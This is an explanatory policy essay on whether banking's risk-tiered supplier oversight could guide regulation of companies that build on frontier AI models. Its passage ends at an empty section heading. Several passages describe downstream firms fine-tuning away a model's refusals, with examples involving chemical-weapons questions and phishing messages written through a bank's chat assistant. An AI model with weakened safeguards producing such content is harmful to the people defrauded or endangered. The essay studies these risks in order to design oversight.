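# Risk-tiered oversight of companies that build on frontier AI models: what banking's outsourcing rules can and cannot offer

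## Who builds on frontier models, and how banks' suppliers are supervised

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Only a few companies train such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These developers control access to their models and sell it to many other businesses. The buyers are called downstream companies because they build on a model that someone else trained. Some write software around the model, some train it further on their own data, and some resell access to it.

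By early 2025, governments had aimed most of their new AI safety rules at developers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) described the gap this could leave. If a developer trains its model to refuse anyone who asks how to acquire chemical weapons, a company that modifies the model may override the refusal. Regulating the people and companies that modify models is difficult because there are so many, from individuals to large corporations, and a uniform rule would probably suit few of them. Anyone who wants to put heavier duties on some downstream companies therefore needs a way to choose which. Banking supervisors have a similar problem with the outside companies that banks rely on, and they have worked on it for longer.

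### One request through the AI supply chain

Suppose a receptionist at a dental practice asks the assistant in the booking software to move an appointment. The practice gets access to the model behind that assistant through several companies. A developer trained the model and allowed a cloud host, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that rents out computing power, to run it in the host's data centres. A reseller, here a regional IT firm, bought access from the host and passed it on to its own customers, with a single bill and a telephone helpline. One of those customers was the small software company that makes the booking product. That company is the integrator, because it built the model into a product and connected it to data, tools or users, in this case a calendar and a patient list. The receptionist is the end user.

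The request travels the other way. The booking software adds its own instructions to the receptionist's sentence, attaches the day's appointments and sends everything through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. The request goes through the reseller's account to the host's computers, where the model produces a reply that returns by the same route. The software company can see everything its product sent, but the host may see only an account in the reseller's name.

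The software company is also an API customer, because it sends requests to a model on somebody else's computers. It would become a fine-tuner if it trained the model further on thousands of old conversations between dental practices and patients, changing the model's behaviour. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) treats fine-tuning as joint production, in which the developer supplies the model and computing power while the downstream company supplies specialised data and knowledge of its field. A developer that works this way at least takes part in the modification. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune the model without asking the developer.

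Companies rarely keep to one role. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, supplies models and operates a chatbot. A cloud company may host other developers' models, train its own and sell finished applications. A role describes a relationship between two companies, so a regulator that gave each company one fixed type would misclassify many of them.

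Nobody knows how many downstream companies there are. Cen and colleagues started from 36 model providers, ran web searches for each month since November 2022, and used a language model to extract from the results who supplies, finances or owns whom. They found about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 documents, the latest from October 2026, and 4,520 after dropping names that appear only rarely. That total overstates the number of companies building on models because it includes investors, universities and public bodies. It also misses companies whose use of a model was never mentioned in the news articles, press releases and company blogs it draws on, and this is probably much the larger error.

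Dividing the work among so many companies makes it cheaper but also makes it less clear who is responsible for the result. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) makes this point about both quality control and legal liability. Suppose the booking assistant sends one patient's details to another. The fault could lie in the model, in the software company's instructions or in the link to the patient list. Williams and colleagues add that neither end of the chain is well placed to prevent such failures alone. Downstream companies often lack the access or information needed to judge the model, and developers cannot foresee every change that others will make to it. Intermediaries add to the complexity, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), although the large cloud companies often supply the intermediary services themselves.

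### The narrower meaning of "deployer"

"Deployer" often means any company that applies a model to a particular purpose. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer use the word this way in *Global AI Governance*, and their examples of companies that build models into their products include the business-software makers Salesforce and SAP. The EU's AI Act defines the word more narrowly. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page on the Act, a deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

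Under that definition, the dental practice in the example is the deployer. The software company is a "provider", because it develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, and more specifically a "downstream provider", because it integrates a model into that system. The reseller fits the Act's terms less well. The nearest is "distributor", which covers companies that make an AI system available on the EU market, but access to a model alone is arguably not a system. A deployer can also take on a provider's obligations by putting its own trademark on an existing high-risk system, as Hacker and colleagues explain.

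### The bank's own responsibility

Banks also rely on other companies. A small bank typically rents its basic software from a core service provider, which processes transactions, keeps the account records and operates the online banking site. Banking rules call any outside company a "third party" if a bank relies on it for a service or reaches customers through it. AI developers can already be third parties in this sense. The OCC (2025) counted artificial intelligence, along with cloud processing and storage, among the essential services that banks buy from outside.

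The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) licenses and supervises national banks in the United States. It shares the supervision of American banks with the Federal Reserve, the central bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. All three start from the principle that a bank may hand a task to a supplier but remains legally responsible for how the supplier performs it. If an outside call centre misleads customers about fees, for example, the supervisor goes to the bank first.

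A bank must therefore oversee its suppliers. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC set out their current expectations in the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), which covers every stage from choosing a supplier to ending the relationship. Examiners check the results mainly by examining the bank. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2023), they assess whether managers can oversee the suppliers and how the relationships affect the bank's risks, and they test transactions that a supplier handled to see whether it followed the law.

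On 11 September 2026 the three American agencies and the regulator of credit unions proposed replacing the 2023 guidance with a less prescriptive text. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, describes a shift from detailed process towards material financial risk. Banks would still be liable for what their suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. The agencies are taking comments until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), so the 2023 guidance still stands. Neither text is binding in itself; its force comes from the underlying banking laws and from examiners' visits.

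This arrangement works only if the bank has some power over its supplier, and a small bank often has little. A few core providers dominate the market. PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026) lists opaque pricing and "deconversion" fees, which a bank pays when it moves its accounts to a rival system, among the reasons a bank's exit plan may not work in practice. Campbell's *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (2026) reports that, according to regulators, core providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt their checks. A bank can examine its own contract with a cloud company, but even a powerful bank has no way to see how many other banks would stop working at the same time if that company had an outage.

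### Direct oversight of a few suppliers

For these reasons regulators also oversee some suppliers directly. The clearest example is in Britain, where the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could hurt the financial system. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee it jointly. They began on 13 July 2026 with four cloud and technology companies, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. A designated supplier must manage the risks to its critical services and keep regulators and client firms informed, especially during major incidents.

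The British regulators have defined this power narrowly. They oversee only the resilience of the services that a supplier provides to UK finance, which excludes a cloud company's dealings with retailers or hospitals. Designation is not a licence to operate, and banks must still check their suppliers and plan for a breakdown. The FCA mentions a similar EU regime under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which calls such suppliers critical ICT third-party providers.

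American regulators supervise suppliers differently. The law firm Hudson Cook, in *OCC Requests Feedback on Community Banks’ Engagement*, reports the OCC's reminder that it can examine certain services as though the client bank performed them on its own premises. By 2012, US regulators had set out in their *Administrative Guidelines* how examiners from several agencies should inspect technology suppliers together. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* include a newer interagency statement, issued on the same day as the proposed guidance, on risk-based supervision of the services that core providers sell to community banks.

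### Why scrutiny comes in tiers

Supervisors have a limited number of examiners, and suppliers differ enormously in the harm they could do. Supervisors therefore try to match their effort to the size and likelihood of the harm, a principle they call proportionality. If they inspected every supplier equally, the company that provides a bank's security guards would take up as many hours as the company that runs its ledgers, and neither would get many. Banks apply the same principle to their own supplier lists. Under the American proposal, Morrison Foerster reports, a bank could decide against keeping an extensive inventory of low-risk suppliers such as law firms, auditors and physical security companies.

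Supervisors treat the banks themselves the same way. In September 2026 the American agencies made more small banks eligible for an examination every 18 months instead of every 12, and as many as 188 community banks may qualify (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*). A few weeks earlier the OCC and the FDIC had told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks.

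Proportionality determines how regulators divide scrutiny among companies, but not how much there should be in total. British regulators describe their new oversight of cloud companies as "proportionate", and it adds to the oversight that existed before. In the same months, American regulators applied the same principle to move towards lighter examination. Whatever the total, a company in a low tier may get almost no attention until something goes wrong, so it matters a great deal who assigns the tiers. Banks mostly sort their own suppliers, and the American proposal would have examiners give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. Under the British regime, the Treasury selects the companies, generally on the regulators' recommendation.

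### Sponsor banks

The banks discussed so far buy services, but a sponsor bank in effect sells the use of its licence, letting a financial technology company, or fintech, offer accounts or loans under it. Customers use the fintech's app, see its brand and may never learn which bank holds their money. Bankers call this "banking-as-a-service", and American Banker's *Regulators issue guidance to community banks on third-party risks* described such partnerships as a hotbed of supervisory activity.

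Often another company connects many fintechs to one or more banks. In a July 2024 joint statement, the FDIC and its fellow agencies called these companies "middleware providers" and "program managers", among other names, and repeated that using them does not reduce the bank's duty to obey the law. The fintech counts as a third party, as a core provider does, although the fintech brings in customers and the core provider keeps systems running.

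When supervisors look at a bank's cloud supplier, they are mainly concerned with dependence risk, the risk that a company or sector is harmed because a supplier fails or withdraws. A downstream company that strips out a model's refusals creates misuse risk, the risk that outsiders are harmed because a company with access to a model uses it badly, weakens its safeguards or lets others do so. The AI developer, like the sponsor bank, is the seller, and the companies to be sorted into tiers are its customers. Banking supervisors drew most of their tiers to find the suppliers that banks cannot do without, which leaves open whether similar tiers could identify the downstream companies that should have more obligations than the rest.

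## Choosing what the tiers should measure

Banks decide which suppliers to examine closely by estimating how much the bank itself would suffer if a supplier failed to deliver. The EU, the UK and the US each have their own version of this test, and the wordings differ enough that a supplier can count as important in one place but not in another.

### How the EU, the UK and the US word the test

DORA, the EU's resilience law, applies the test to the function that a supplier supports, such as taking payments or keeping accounts. Under the definition, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, a function is "critical or important" if a disruption to it would do material harm to a financial firm's results, or would seriously weaken or interrupt what the firm provides. A function also qualifies if its "discontinued, defective or failed performance" would materially impair the firm's compliance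 with its licence terms or financial services law. Because this compliance part includes "defective" performance, it can cover a supplier whose system stays up but produces wrong results, while the rest of the definition is about interruptions.

In April 2023, EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions regulator, received a request for a detailed catalogue of critical or important functions (*DORA001*). In *DORA019*, which answers a similar question about what a "function" is, EIOPA pointed out that each financial firm has its own internal taxonomy of functions. Two banks that buy the same service can therefore label it differently and both be right.

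British regulators apply the test to the arrangement with the supplier. The definition in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Notification of Third-Party Arrangements and Operational Incident Reporting Instrument 2026* covers an arrangement "of such importance that a disruption or failure" in the service could cause certain kinds of harm. These harms reflect the job of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The law firm TLT lists them as a risk to the regulated firm's safety and soundness, or serious doubt about whether it can still meet the conditions of its authorisation or the PRA's fundamental rules or resilience requirements.

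The FCA describes a single British approach to materiality that each regulator applies according to its own statutory objectives. The FCA's objectives include protecting consumers, so harm to a firm's clients should weigh more in its version than in the PRA's. Firms must start reporting their material arrangements under the new regime on 18 March 2027, according to the FCA's *PS26/2* (2026). The PRA's *PS7/26* (2026) attributes the change partly to firms' growing reliance on outside services.

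The American guidance of 2023 applies the test to activities. An activity may be "critical" if it could leave the bank facing "significant risk if the third party fails to meet expectations", if it has "significant customer impacts", or if it has a significant impact on the bank's finances or operations. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC first proposed including activities that needed a "significant investment", but dropped the phrase as imprecise after some commenters asked whether it meant a particular sum. They left each bank to identify its own critical activities, noting that these may differ from bank to bank. A critical activity calls for closer checks on the supplier before the bank signs a contract and closer monitoring afterwards, and the bank's board may have to approve the plan.

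This freedom makes the results uneven. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026) draws on a roundtable of banks, technology suppliers, and current and former regulators, which Anthropic attended. Participants said that examiners applied the guidance differently depending on the agency, the region and the individual in charge, and that some used it as a checklist. They still wanted to keep the 2023 text largely as it was. A detailed official document helps a bank get information out of a reluctant supplier, because the bank can point to the page that tells it to ask.

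### The American proposal of September 2026

The agencies instead proposed, on 11 September 2026, to abolish the category of critical activities and have banks assess the size and likelihood of the harm from each relationship. "Higher-risk" relationships would get the closest attention. As Morrison Foerster summarises the definition, a relationship is higher-risk if its disruption could "result in a non-trivial violation of law or regulation", or if a disruption is materially likely and could materially harm the bank's financial condition. The law firm expects many relationships that banks now call critical to qualify as higher-risk.

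Some supplier relationships would drop out because "significant customer impacts" would no longer be enough to include them. A supplier that treated thousands of customers badly would count only if the treatment broke the law or cost the bank a material amount. According to Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs*, the FDIC and OCC read "harm to a bank's financial condition" under a related rule from August 2026 as losses or other damage to its capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. If the agencies read the proposal the same way, bad treatment that broke no law would count only once it had damaged the bank's finances in one of these ways.

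Examiners could once treat a supplier's scandals as a risk to a bank's reputation. In April 2026 the OCC and FDIC removed "reputation risk" from their supervision, after an executive order against banks that close accounts for political reasons. Cooley's *Agencies Strip Reputation Risk From Interagency Supervisory Guidance* also says that the Federal Reserve was expected to follow. This narrows the ways harm to people outside a bank can affect how American supervisors treat the bank.

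The 2023 test still applies for now, because Newsroom America reports that the agencies plan to rescind the old guidance only when they finalise its replacement.

### An AI customer-service supplier under each test

Suppose a mid-sized bank replaces most of its telephone helpline with a chat assistant from a software company, which runs it on a frontier model through the developer's API. The assistant answers questions about fees, takes reports of stolen cards and opens payment disputes, and four in five customer contacts now begin with it. A bank in any of the three jurisdictions would have to assess this contract. In Britain it would have to do so even if the contract did not count as outsourcing, since TLT includes AI and machine-learning tools among the third-party services that fall outside that term.

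The result depends mostly on what happens when the assistant goes down.

| Test | Staff can take over within the hour | The assistant is the only channel |
|---|---|---|
| EU: critical or important function | Probably not | Yes, if customers cannot report stolen cards |
| UK (PRA): material arrangement | Probably not | Possibly, through the resilience requirements |
| US 2023: critical activity | Probably, because of the impact on customers | Yes |
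| US 2026 proposal: higher-risk relationship | Probably not | Yes, if an outage would make the bank break the law |

A bank could argue with several of these answers. The stolen-card case is the hardest to argue with, because EU payment law requires banks to give customers a way to report a lost card at all times. Under the American proposal, the most likely problem is disputes, because federal rules set deadlines for investigating an electronic payment that a customer says is wrong. The 2023 guidance stands out because effects on customers are enough by themselves, even if a fully staffed call centre is available.

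An assistant that keeps running but misstates the bank's fees is a harder case. The EU definition includes the word "defective", so it covers this case if the errors put the bank seriously out of compliance. The 2023 guidance covers it as a supplier's failure "to meet expectations". The proposed definition is based on the disruption of a relationship, and it is unclear whether a wrong answer counts as a disruption.

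American banks also have separate guidance on testing the models they use, but the version that the agencies issued on 17 April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes. Oversight of this product therefore relies more on the supplier test. One participant in the Consumer Bankers Association's roundtable cited the exclusion as an example of a change that could damage banks' oversight of third parties.

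### Harm to the buyer and harm to outsiders

Now suppose the software company fine-tunes the model on old conversations so that the assistant stops refusing awkward questions from customers, and the training also weakens the model's other refusals. A stranger discovers that the bank's chat window will write convincing phishing messages and uses them to defraud customers of other companies. The assistant still works, the bank's own customers are content, and the bank's only loss is a slightly larger usage bill. Until somebody traces the messages to the chat window, the bank would have no reason under any of the four tests to move this supplier up a tier.

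The tests miss the problem because they measure dependence risk, and the fraud is a case of misuse risk. Most of the worry about downstream companies concerns misuse, as in Williams and colleagues' example of the overridden refusal. New banking rules still focus on dependence. The EU banking regulator's October 2026 guidelines are meant to keep large banks running when a key technology supplier breaks down or stops delivering (Hodge, 2026, *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms*).

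A bank examines its suppliers to protect itself, whereas a developer that sorted its API customers into tiers would be examining its buyers to protect people who have no contract with the developer or those buyers.

Several facts that make a supplier important to a bank are poor guides to misuse. A core provider that serves hundreds of banks deserves attention for its size, but three people with a badly modified model could do serious damage without any paying customers. Substitutability, meaning how easily a customer could move to another supplier, even works in reverse. A bank can worry less about a supplier it could replace in a week, but a developer gets no such reassurance when a customer could move to a rival's model that quickly, because refusing to serve that customer may achieve very little.

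The case for letting companies set their own tiers is weaker for AI developers than for banks. Regulators can leave a bank some discretion because the bank bears the consequences of many of its own mistakes. If it underrates the risk of relying on the company that keeps its ledgers, and that company fails, the bank's own branches stop working. If a developer underrates the risk of a customer that sends phishing messages, the mistake harms the people who are deceived, and the developer has already collected the usage fees. Lawsuits and bad publicity give developers reasons to be careful, but these reasons are weaker than a bank's interest in its own survival, and they apply only when somebody can connect the harm to the customer.

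Developers have one advantage over banks, in that they usually have more bargaining power than the small software companies they sell to. A developer can ask how such a company will use the model and refuse access if the answers are poor, although a customer large enough to take its business elsewhere is harder to press. Banks, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's report, often lack the bargaining power to obtain information or audit rights from dominant cloud and AI suppliers.

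### Where the banking tests do carry over

The banking tests are still useful for finding integrators that matter because many people depend on them. For example, a company's assistant might sort incoming patient messages for a thousand clinics and mark the urgent ones. If the developer withdrew the model or an update broke the sorting, urgent messages would sit unread in all the clinics at once. Each clinic would be in the position of a bank whose core provider had failed. A regulator could identify this integrator with the 2023 American test almost unchanged, because the effect on customers would be plain. But the test would find only companies of this sort, and the obvious remedies, such as a backup model and notice before changes, would not address a customer that removes the model's refusals.

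Sponsor banking offers a better reply because the supplier is already responsible for what its customers do. If a fintech fails to check who is opening accounts under the bank's licence and criminals launder money through them, supervisors can treat the failure as the bank's own and penalise the bank. The draft of the 2023 guidance had generally excluded customer relationships from the "business arrangements" that a bank must manage. The agencies deleted the exclusion because some business relationships have features of a customer relationship, so a sponsor bank now has less room to argue that a fintech is merely a customer and falls outside its oversight.

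In this setting, a test of the bank's legal exposure also captures harm to outsiders, because the laws against money laundering and deceiving consumers protect people other than the bank and bind the bank directly. A fintech that endangers those people therefore creates a risk of a "non-trivial violation" for the bank, and it would qualify as higher-risk under the proposed American definition as worded.

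The banking test can sort companies by the harm they do to outsiders only if the law makes the supplier responsible for that harm. In most places, no general law makes a developer answerable for the conduct of each company that calls its model. The software company in the phishing example could therefore cause a great deal of harm without putting the developer in breach of any duty. A regulator could copy the sponsor-bank arrangement for AI, but it would first have to make developers legally responsible for what those companies do.

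Banking practice also suggests that tiers should measure each relationship rather than the company as a whole. Mittal (2026), in *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin*, welcomes an FDIC plan to help community banks evaluate fintechs but argues that it cannot account for the specific risks of two companies working in partnership. Similarly, under the 2023 guidance, a bank's earlier experience with a supplier does not replace checks on the particular activity it is about to hand over. A software company might use one account with a developer to run bank assistants and another to build tools that probe networks for weaknesses. The developer would learn little about either account from a single certificate for the company.

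### What an AI scheme could measure

Five properties of a downstream company's access come closer to misuse risk than the banking measures do.

The most direct measure is the set of capabilities the company can unlock. A developer may relax some refusals for a security company that needs working attack code to test its clients' defences. That company can then do things an ordinary subscriber cannot, and so can anyone who steals its login. This measure is the easiest of the five to establish because the developer knows which restrictions it has lifted. But it covers only the capabilities the developer meant to release.

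Measuring changes to the model would capture some of the remaining risk. A company that fine-tunes a model can weaken its safeguards deliberately or by accident, as the supplier of the bank's assistant did. If the training runs on the developer's computers, the developer can compare the model's behaviour before and after. If the company has downloaded the model's weights, nobody else may know that it has changed the model. The size of the change is also a poor guide to risk, because a short training run on badly chosen examples may do more harm than a long one on routine paperwork.

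An integrator can make a model riskier without changing it, by letting it act through tools. An assistant that can only look up a balance may embarrass the bank, while one that can change a customer's address and order a new card could help a thief empty an account. A regulator could grade tools by what they can change and whether a person must approve the action. The developer sees the model's requests to these tools, but often cannot tell what happens when the integrator's software carries them out.

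Sensitivity of use depends on the setting, since a wrong answer matters more in a hospital or a loan application than in a recipe app. This measure suits harm from errors better than harm from misuse, because a person who wants help with a weapon will not declare a sensitive use.

The number of people reached is the measure most similar to those used in banking, and it is useful for the clinics' message-sorter. Like the banking measures, it overlooks small companies. Reach should include everyone affected, not only account holders, since the victims of the phishing messages never opened the bank's chat window.

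How a regulator combines these properties matters as much as which ones it picks. The banking tests join their conditions with "or", so meeting any one is enough. That approach would also work well for AI companies. A regulator could put a company in the top tier for dangerous capabilities alone or for reach alone, and then attach different duties to each. Adding up a score for each property, though a natural design, could rank three people with access to attack code below the supplier of the bank's assistant, because they serve few people and work in no sensitive sector.

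### Models, uses or companies

Capabilities and modifications are properties of a model, sensitivity is a property of a use, and reach is closer to a property of a company. Lawmakers disagree over whether the model, the use or the company should trigger regulation.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the fullest case for regulating companies. It proposes that rules for frontier AI apply to large developers as organisations, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research or computing power. It compares this approach with financial services and insurance, where risky products also change quickly and American law often regulates the firm. Company-level rules could cover risks that aren't specific to one model, such as theft of secret algorithms or sabotage by staff.

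Much of the paper criticizes rules triggered by a model's characteristics. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and an amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini. These models improve their answers by spending more computing power on each question, which made the scale of training a worse guide to ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, although it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

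They add that operations are hard to count. A regulator would have to decide whether to include the computing power used to produce artificial training data, and whether to count a training run twice if it failed and restarted. Different American states could give different answers, and a developer could design its training to stay just under the threshold. A computing-power threshold for fine-tuners would have the same problems.

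They object to use-based rules because the cost of compliance falls on the businesses that adopt AI. If that cost is high, fewer businesses will adopt it, which eventually hurts developers too. They cite the EU's AI Act and the American state bills that followed it. This is a fair warning for anyone designing duties for downstream companies, since those companies are the adopters. Tiers address part of the problem, because a good scheme would leave most of these companies alone.

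Ball and Ramakrishnan aim their company-level rules at perhaps five to ten American firms and do not ask for them to replace everything else. Their spending trigger would not work for companies that build on those firms' models. At the frontier, spending tracks danger reasonably well because creating a new level of capability costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but a downstream company buys that capability ready-made. A spending threshold would cover a large bank with a big AI budget and miss three people who had trained a model to stop refusing harmful requests at a tiny fraction of the cost.

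One of their arguments against model-based rules even strengthens the case for overseeing downstream companies. They point out that an AI system's risks come partly from its "scaffolding", the software and hardware around the model. Integrators build much of that scaffolding, so a regime that covered only large developers would leave out the companies that decide which tools the bank's assistant can use.

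Banking rules use more than one of the three. The bank, as a company, holds the licence and is responsible for compliance, while the activity or function determines how much scrutiny a supplier gets. An AI scheme could likewise make the downstream company responsible and set a tier for each kind of access according to what the company does with it. But a company could exploit this by spreading a risky project over several accounts or subsidiaries so that each looks harmless. If the regulator instead applied the highest tier to the whole company, the supplier of the bank's assistant would face the strictest duties on its appointment reminders because another of its teams tests malware. A sensible compromise would apply duties about the product to each account, and duties about security and staff to the whole company, because a stolen password or a dishonest employee can affect several accounts.

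## Finding out who the customers are

A regulator can attach duties to an account or a company only if somebody has a record of it. Banks keep lists of their suppliers, whereas an AI scheme would need the customer lists that developers, cloud hosts and resellers hold. The banking lists are still worth studying because EU regulators have combined many firms' lists into one map of suppliers.

### The EU's register of technology contracts

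DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out the standard linked tables that every firm fills in. For each contract, the firm records the supplier, the kind of service, the start and end dates and the past year's cost. The firm identifies a corporate supplier by an official code, such as the 20-character Legal Entity Identifier, and names the group that ultimately owns it. The register therefore shows when two subsidiaries with different names belong to the same group.

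The firm must also link each service to the function it supports and state whether that function is critical or important. If it is, the firm must record how much notice each side must give to end the contract, which country the data is stored in, and how heavily the function relies on the service, on a four-step scale that ends at "full reliance". For these functions, the firm also grades how hard the supplier would be to replace, states whether it has an exit plan, and gives the date of its last audit of the service. Certificates from the supplier do not count as audits. A firm that has never carried out an audit must enter the date 31 December 9999.

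The register also covers subcontractors. The direct supplier has rank 1, its subcontractors have rank 2, and so on along the chain. The bank whose chat assistant handles most customer contacts would enter the software company at rank 1, the model's developer at rank 2 and any cloud company that runs the model for the developer at rank 3. But a firm generally has to list subcontractors only where the service supports a critical or important function, and only those whose disruption would impair the service's security or continuity. If the bank decided that the assistant did not support such a function, its register would list only the software company for that service, and regulators would not learn from it that the bank depended on the developer.

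The EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities use the registers to look for suppliers that matter to the whole financial sector. According to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), an announcement by the securities authority, ESMA, they started from the registers' data, assessed the candidates and published a list of critical suppliers on 18 November 2025. The official codes make this search possible. If forty banks buy payment software from forty small companies that all run on the same cloud, the authorities could find the cloud company's code at rank 2 in forty registers.

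### The looser American inventory

Since 2023, American regulators have expected each bank to keep an inventory of all its third-party relationships. These inventories cover more suppliers than the EU register because they include lawyers and security guards as well as technology companies. But each bank compiles its inventory in its own way, without shared codes or ranks, mostly for its own use and that of visiting examiners. The Bank Service Company Act separately requires banks to notify their regulator of certain service contracts, though these notices contain far less information than an entry in the EU register.

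The proposal of September 2026 would let banks leave low-risk suppliers off their inventories, and it describes an inventory only as something that "may be useful", as Morrison Foerster reports. Regulators would lose little of their view of the whole sector, because they never pooled the inventories. The bank, however, could miss a change in a supplier's risk. If an audit firm started putting the bank's confidential files into an AI tool, a bank that no longer listed the firm would have nothing to prompt it to reassess the risk.

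Britain will have a narrower central list. From March 2027, firms will have to report their material arrangements only, so this list too will depend on each firm's judgment of which ones are material.

### What developers ask of their API customers

According to its *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may require an organisation to verify itself before using certain models or features. The organisation must supply its legal name, address, official documents and, if asked, a tax or registration number, and accurately describe its activities or intended use. OpenAI may check these details against official records and screen the applicant for risk. For some customers, a person must also show a physical government ID and, if asked, provide a selfie. That person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to open accounts in bulk.

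Anthropic is introducing similar checks "for a few use cases", according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. A customer may face them when it tries to use certain capabilities or during a routine platform check. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and its representative shows an ID. Persona Identities, an outside verification company, collects and holds the images.

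Neither developer verifies every customer. An OpenAI customer that fails the check can keep its existing access, so verification controls access to particular models but does not produce a full register of customers. The developer may have little more than an email address and a payment method for a customer it has not asked to verify.

OpenAI started the checks in April 2025 partly for safety reasons. Dataconomy quotes its explanation that "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies, and suggests that OpenAI may also have wanted to stop rivals from copying its technology. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that the checks would also let OpenAI block developers from particular countries and tie each developer to a single client organisation. Checks designed for these purposes would not necessarily collect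 what a safety regulator needs, which would include information about what each customer's product can do.

Developers learn more about their customers by watching how they use the models. Anthropic's safeguards team monitors for breaches of its rules and can warn a customer, slow its access or cut it off, according to the company's *Usage Policy*. If a company signs up as a recipe app but then sends requests about scanning networks for weak points, the developer can see that the description was wrong or out of date. If the developer assigned the company's risk tier from the sign-up form alone, the tier would stay wrong.

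Monitoring works less well on an integrator's users. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises integrators to give each end user an ID, but lets them choose whether to send the IDs with their requests. Anthropic wants any IDs it receives scrambled, so that it can link requests from the same person without learning who they are. If the bank's chat assistant sent no IDs, requests from the stranger who used it to write phishing messages would be mixed in with those from thousands of customers asking about fees.

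Even with these tools, a developer could often only guess how sensitive a use was, and it usually wouldn't know how many people the product reached. It might also miss that two customers had the same owner, a link that European banks have to record for their suppliers. Each developer holds only its own customer list, so a company suspended by one developer can apply to another that may not know about the suspension.

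### Proposals for know-your-customer rules

To prevent money laundering, the law requires banks to verify a new customer's identity, find out what the account is for and watch for transactions that do not fit. Several people have proposed a version of these know-your-customer rules for AI.

In *Governing AI* (2023), Microsoft proposed a know-your-customer rule for access to models. For sensitive uses of powerful models, the company that deals directly with the customer would have to know who that customer is, whether that company is the developer, a cloud host or the maker of an application. Other proposals concern computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies check customers who rent enough of it to train a frontier model. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American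 cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training certain large models. Both would mostly miss a company that sends requests to a finished model, because it does not rent the computers itself, so Microsoft's proposal is the relevant one for downstream companies.

The best argument for requiring developers to verify their customers' identities is that risk tiers cannot work without it. If a developer knows which legal entity is behind each account, a company cannot escape the strictest tier by splitting a risky project across several accounts. Bans are also more effective when a banned company cannot return under a new email address. A developer that checks its customers voluntarily may lose some of them to a less careful rival, but a law that bound every developer would remove that risk.

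Privacy is the most common objection. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* notes that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy lists facial geometry templates, which Illinois law treats as biometric information, among the data it can collect. Anthropic says it does not train models on verification data and that Persona may use the data only for verification and fraud prevention. Those are real limits, but a stolen face template, unlike a stolen password, is a lasting problem, and a rule covering every customer would create a very large store of templates. A regulator could reduce the problem by checking customer companies through official registries and asking for a person's ID only in the higher tiers.

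The cost of checking customers depends on what the rule requires. Software can cheaply compare a registration number with an official record, but people are needed to read what each customer intends to do. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of 100,000 customers, the work would occupy about ten people for a year, which a leading developer could easily afford. A regional reseller with a few hundred customers would have far less to read, but it would still have to set up the checks, store the documents safely and learn what a suspicious application looks like.

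The rule could also exclude small users who have done nothing wrong. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a solo developer describes submitting a Taiwanese national ID in Chinese for an account in English. The system found a mismatch and locked the form, so the developer could not try again with a passport. One complaint does not show how often such failures happen, but according to OpenAI's help page, staff cannot manually override a result. A large company is more likely to have another employee, another document or an account manager to turn to.

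Exempting small companies would solve this but defeat the scheme's purpose, since a three-person company with access to attack code is among the customers it is most important to find. Basing the exemption on capability makes more sense. A solo developer who builds a recipe app on an ordinary model could go without a check, but one who wants the restrictions on attack code lifted could not. OpenAI's practice of leaving existing access in place is close to this, provided that the freely available models are the less dangerous ones.

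### Customers who come through a cloud or a reseller

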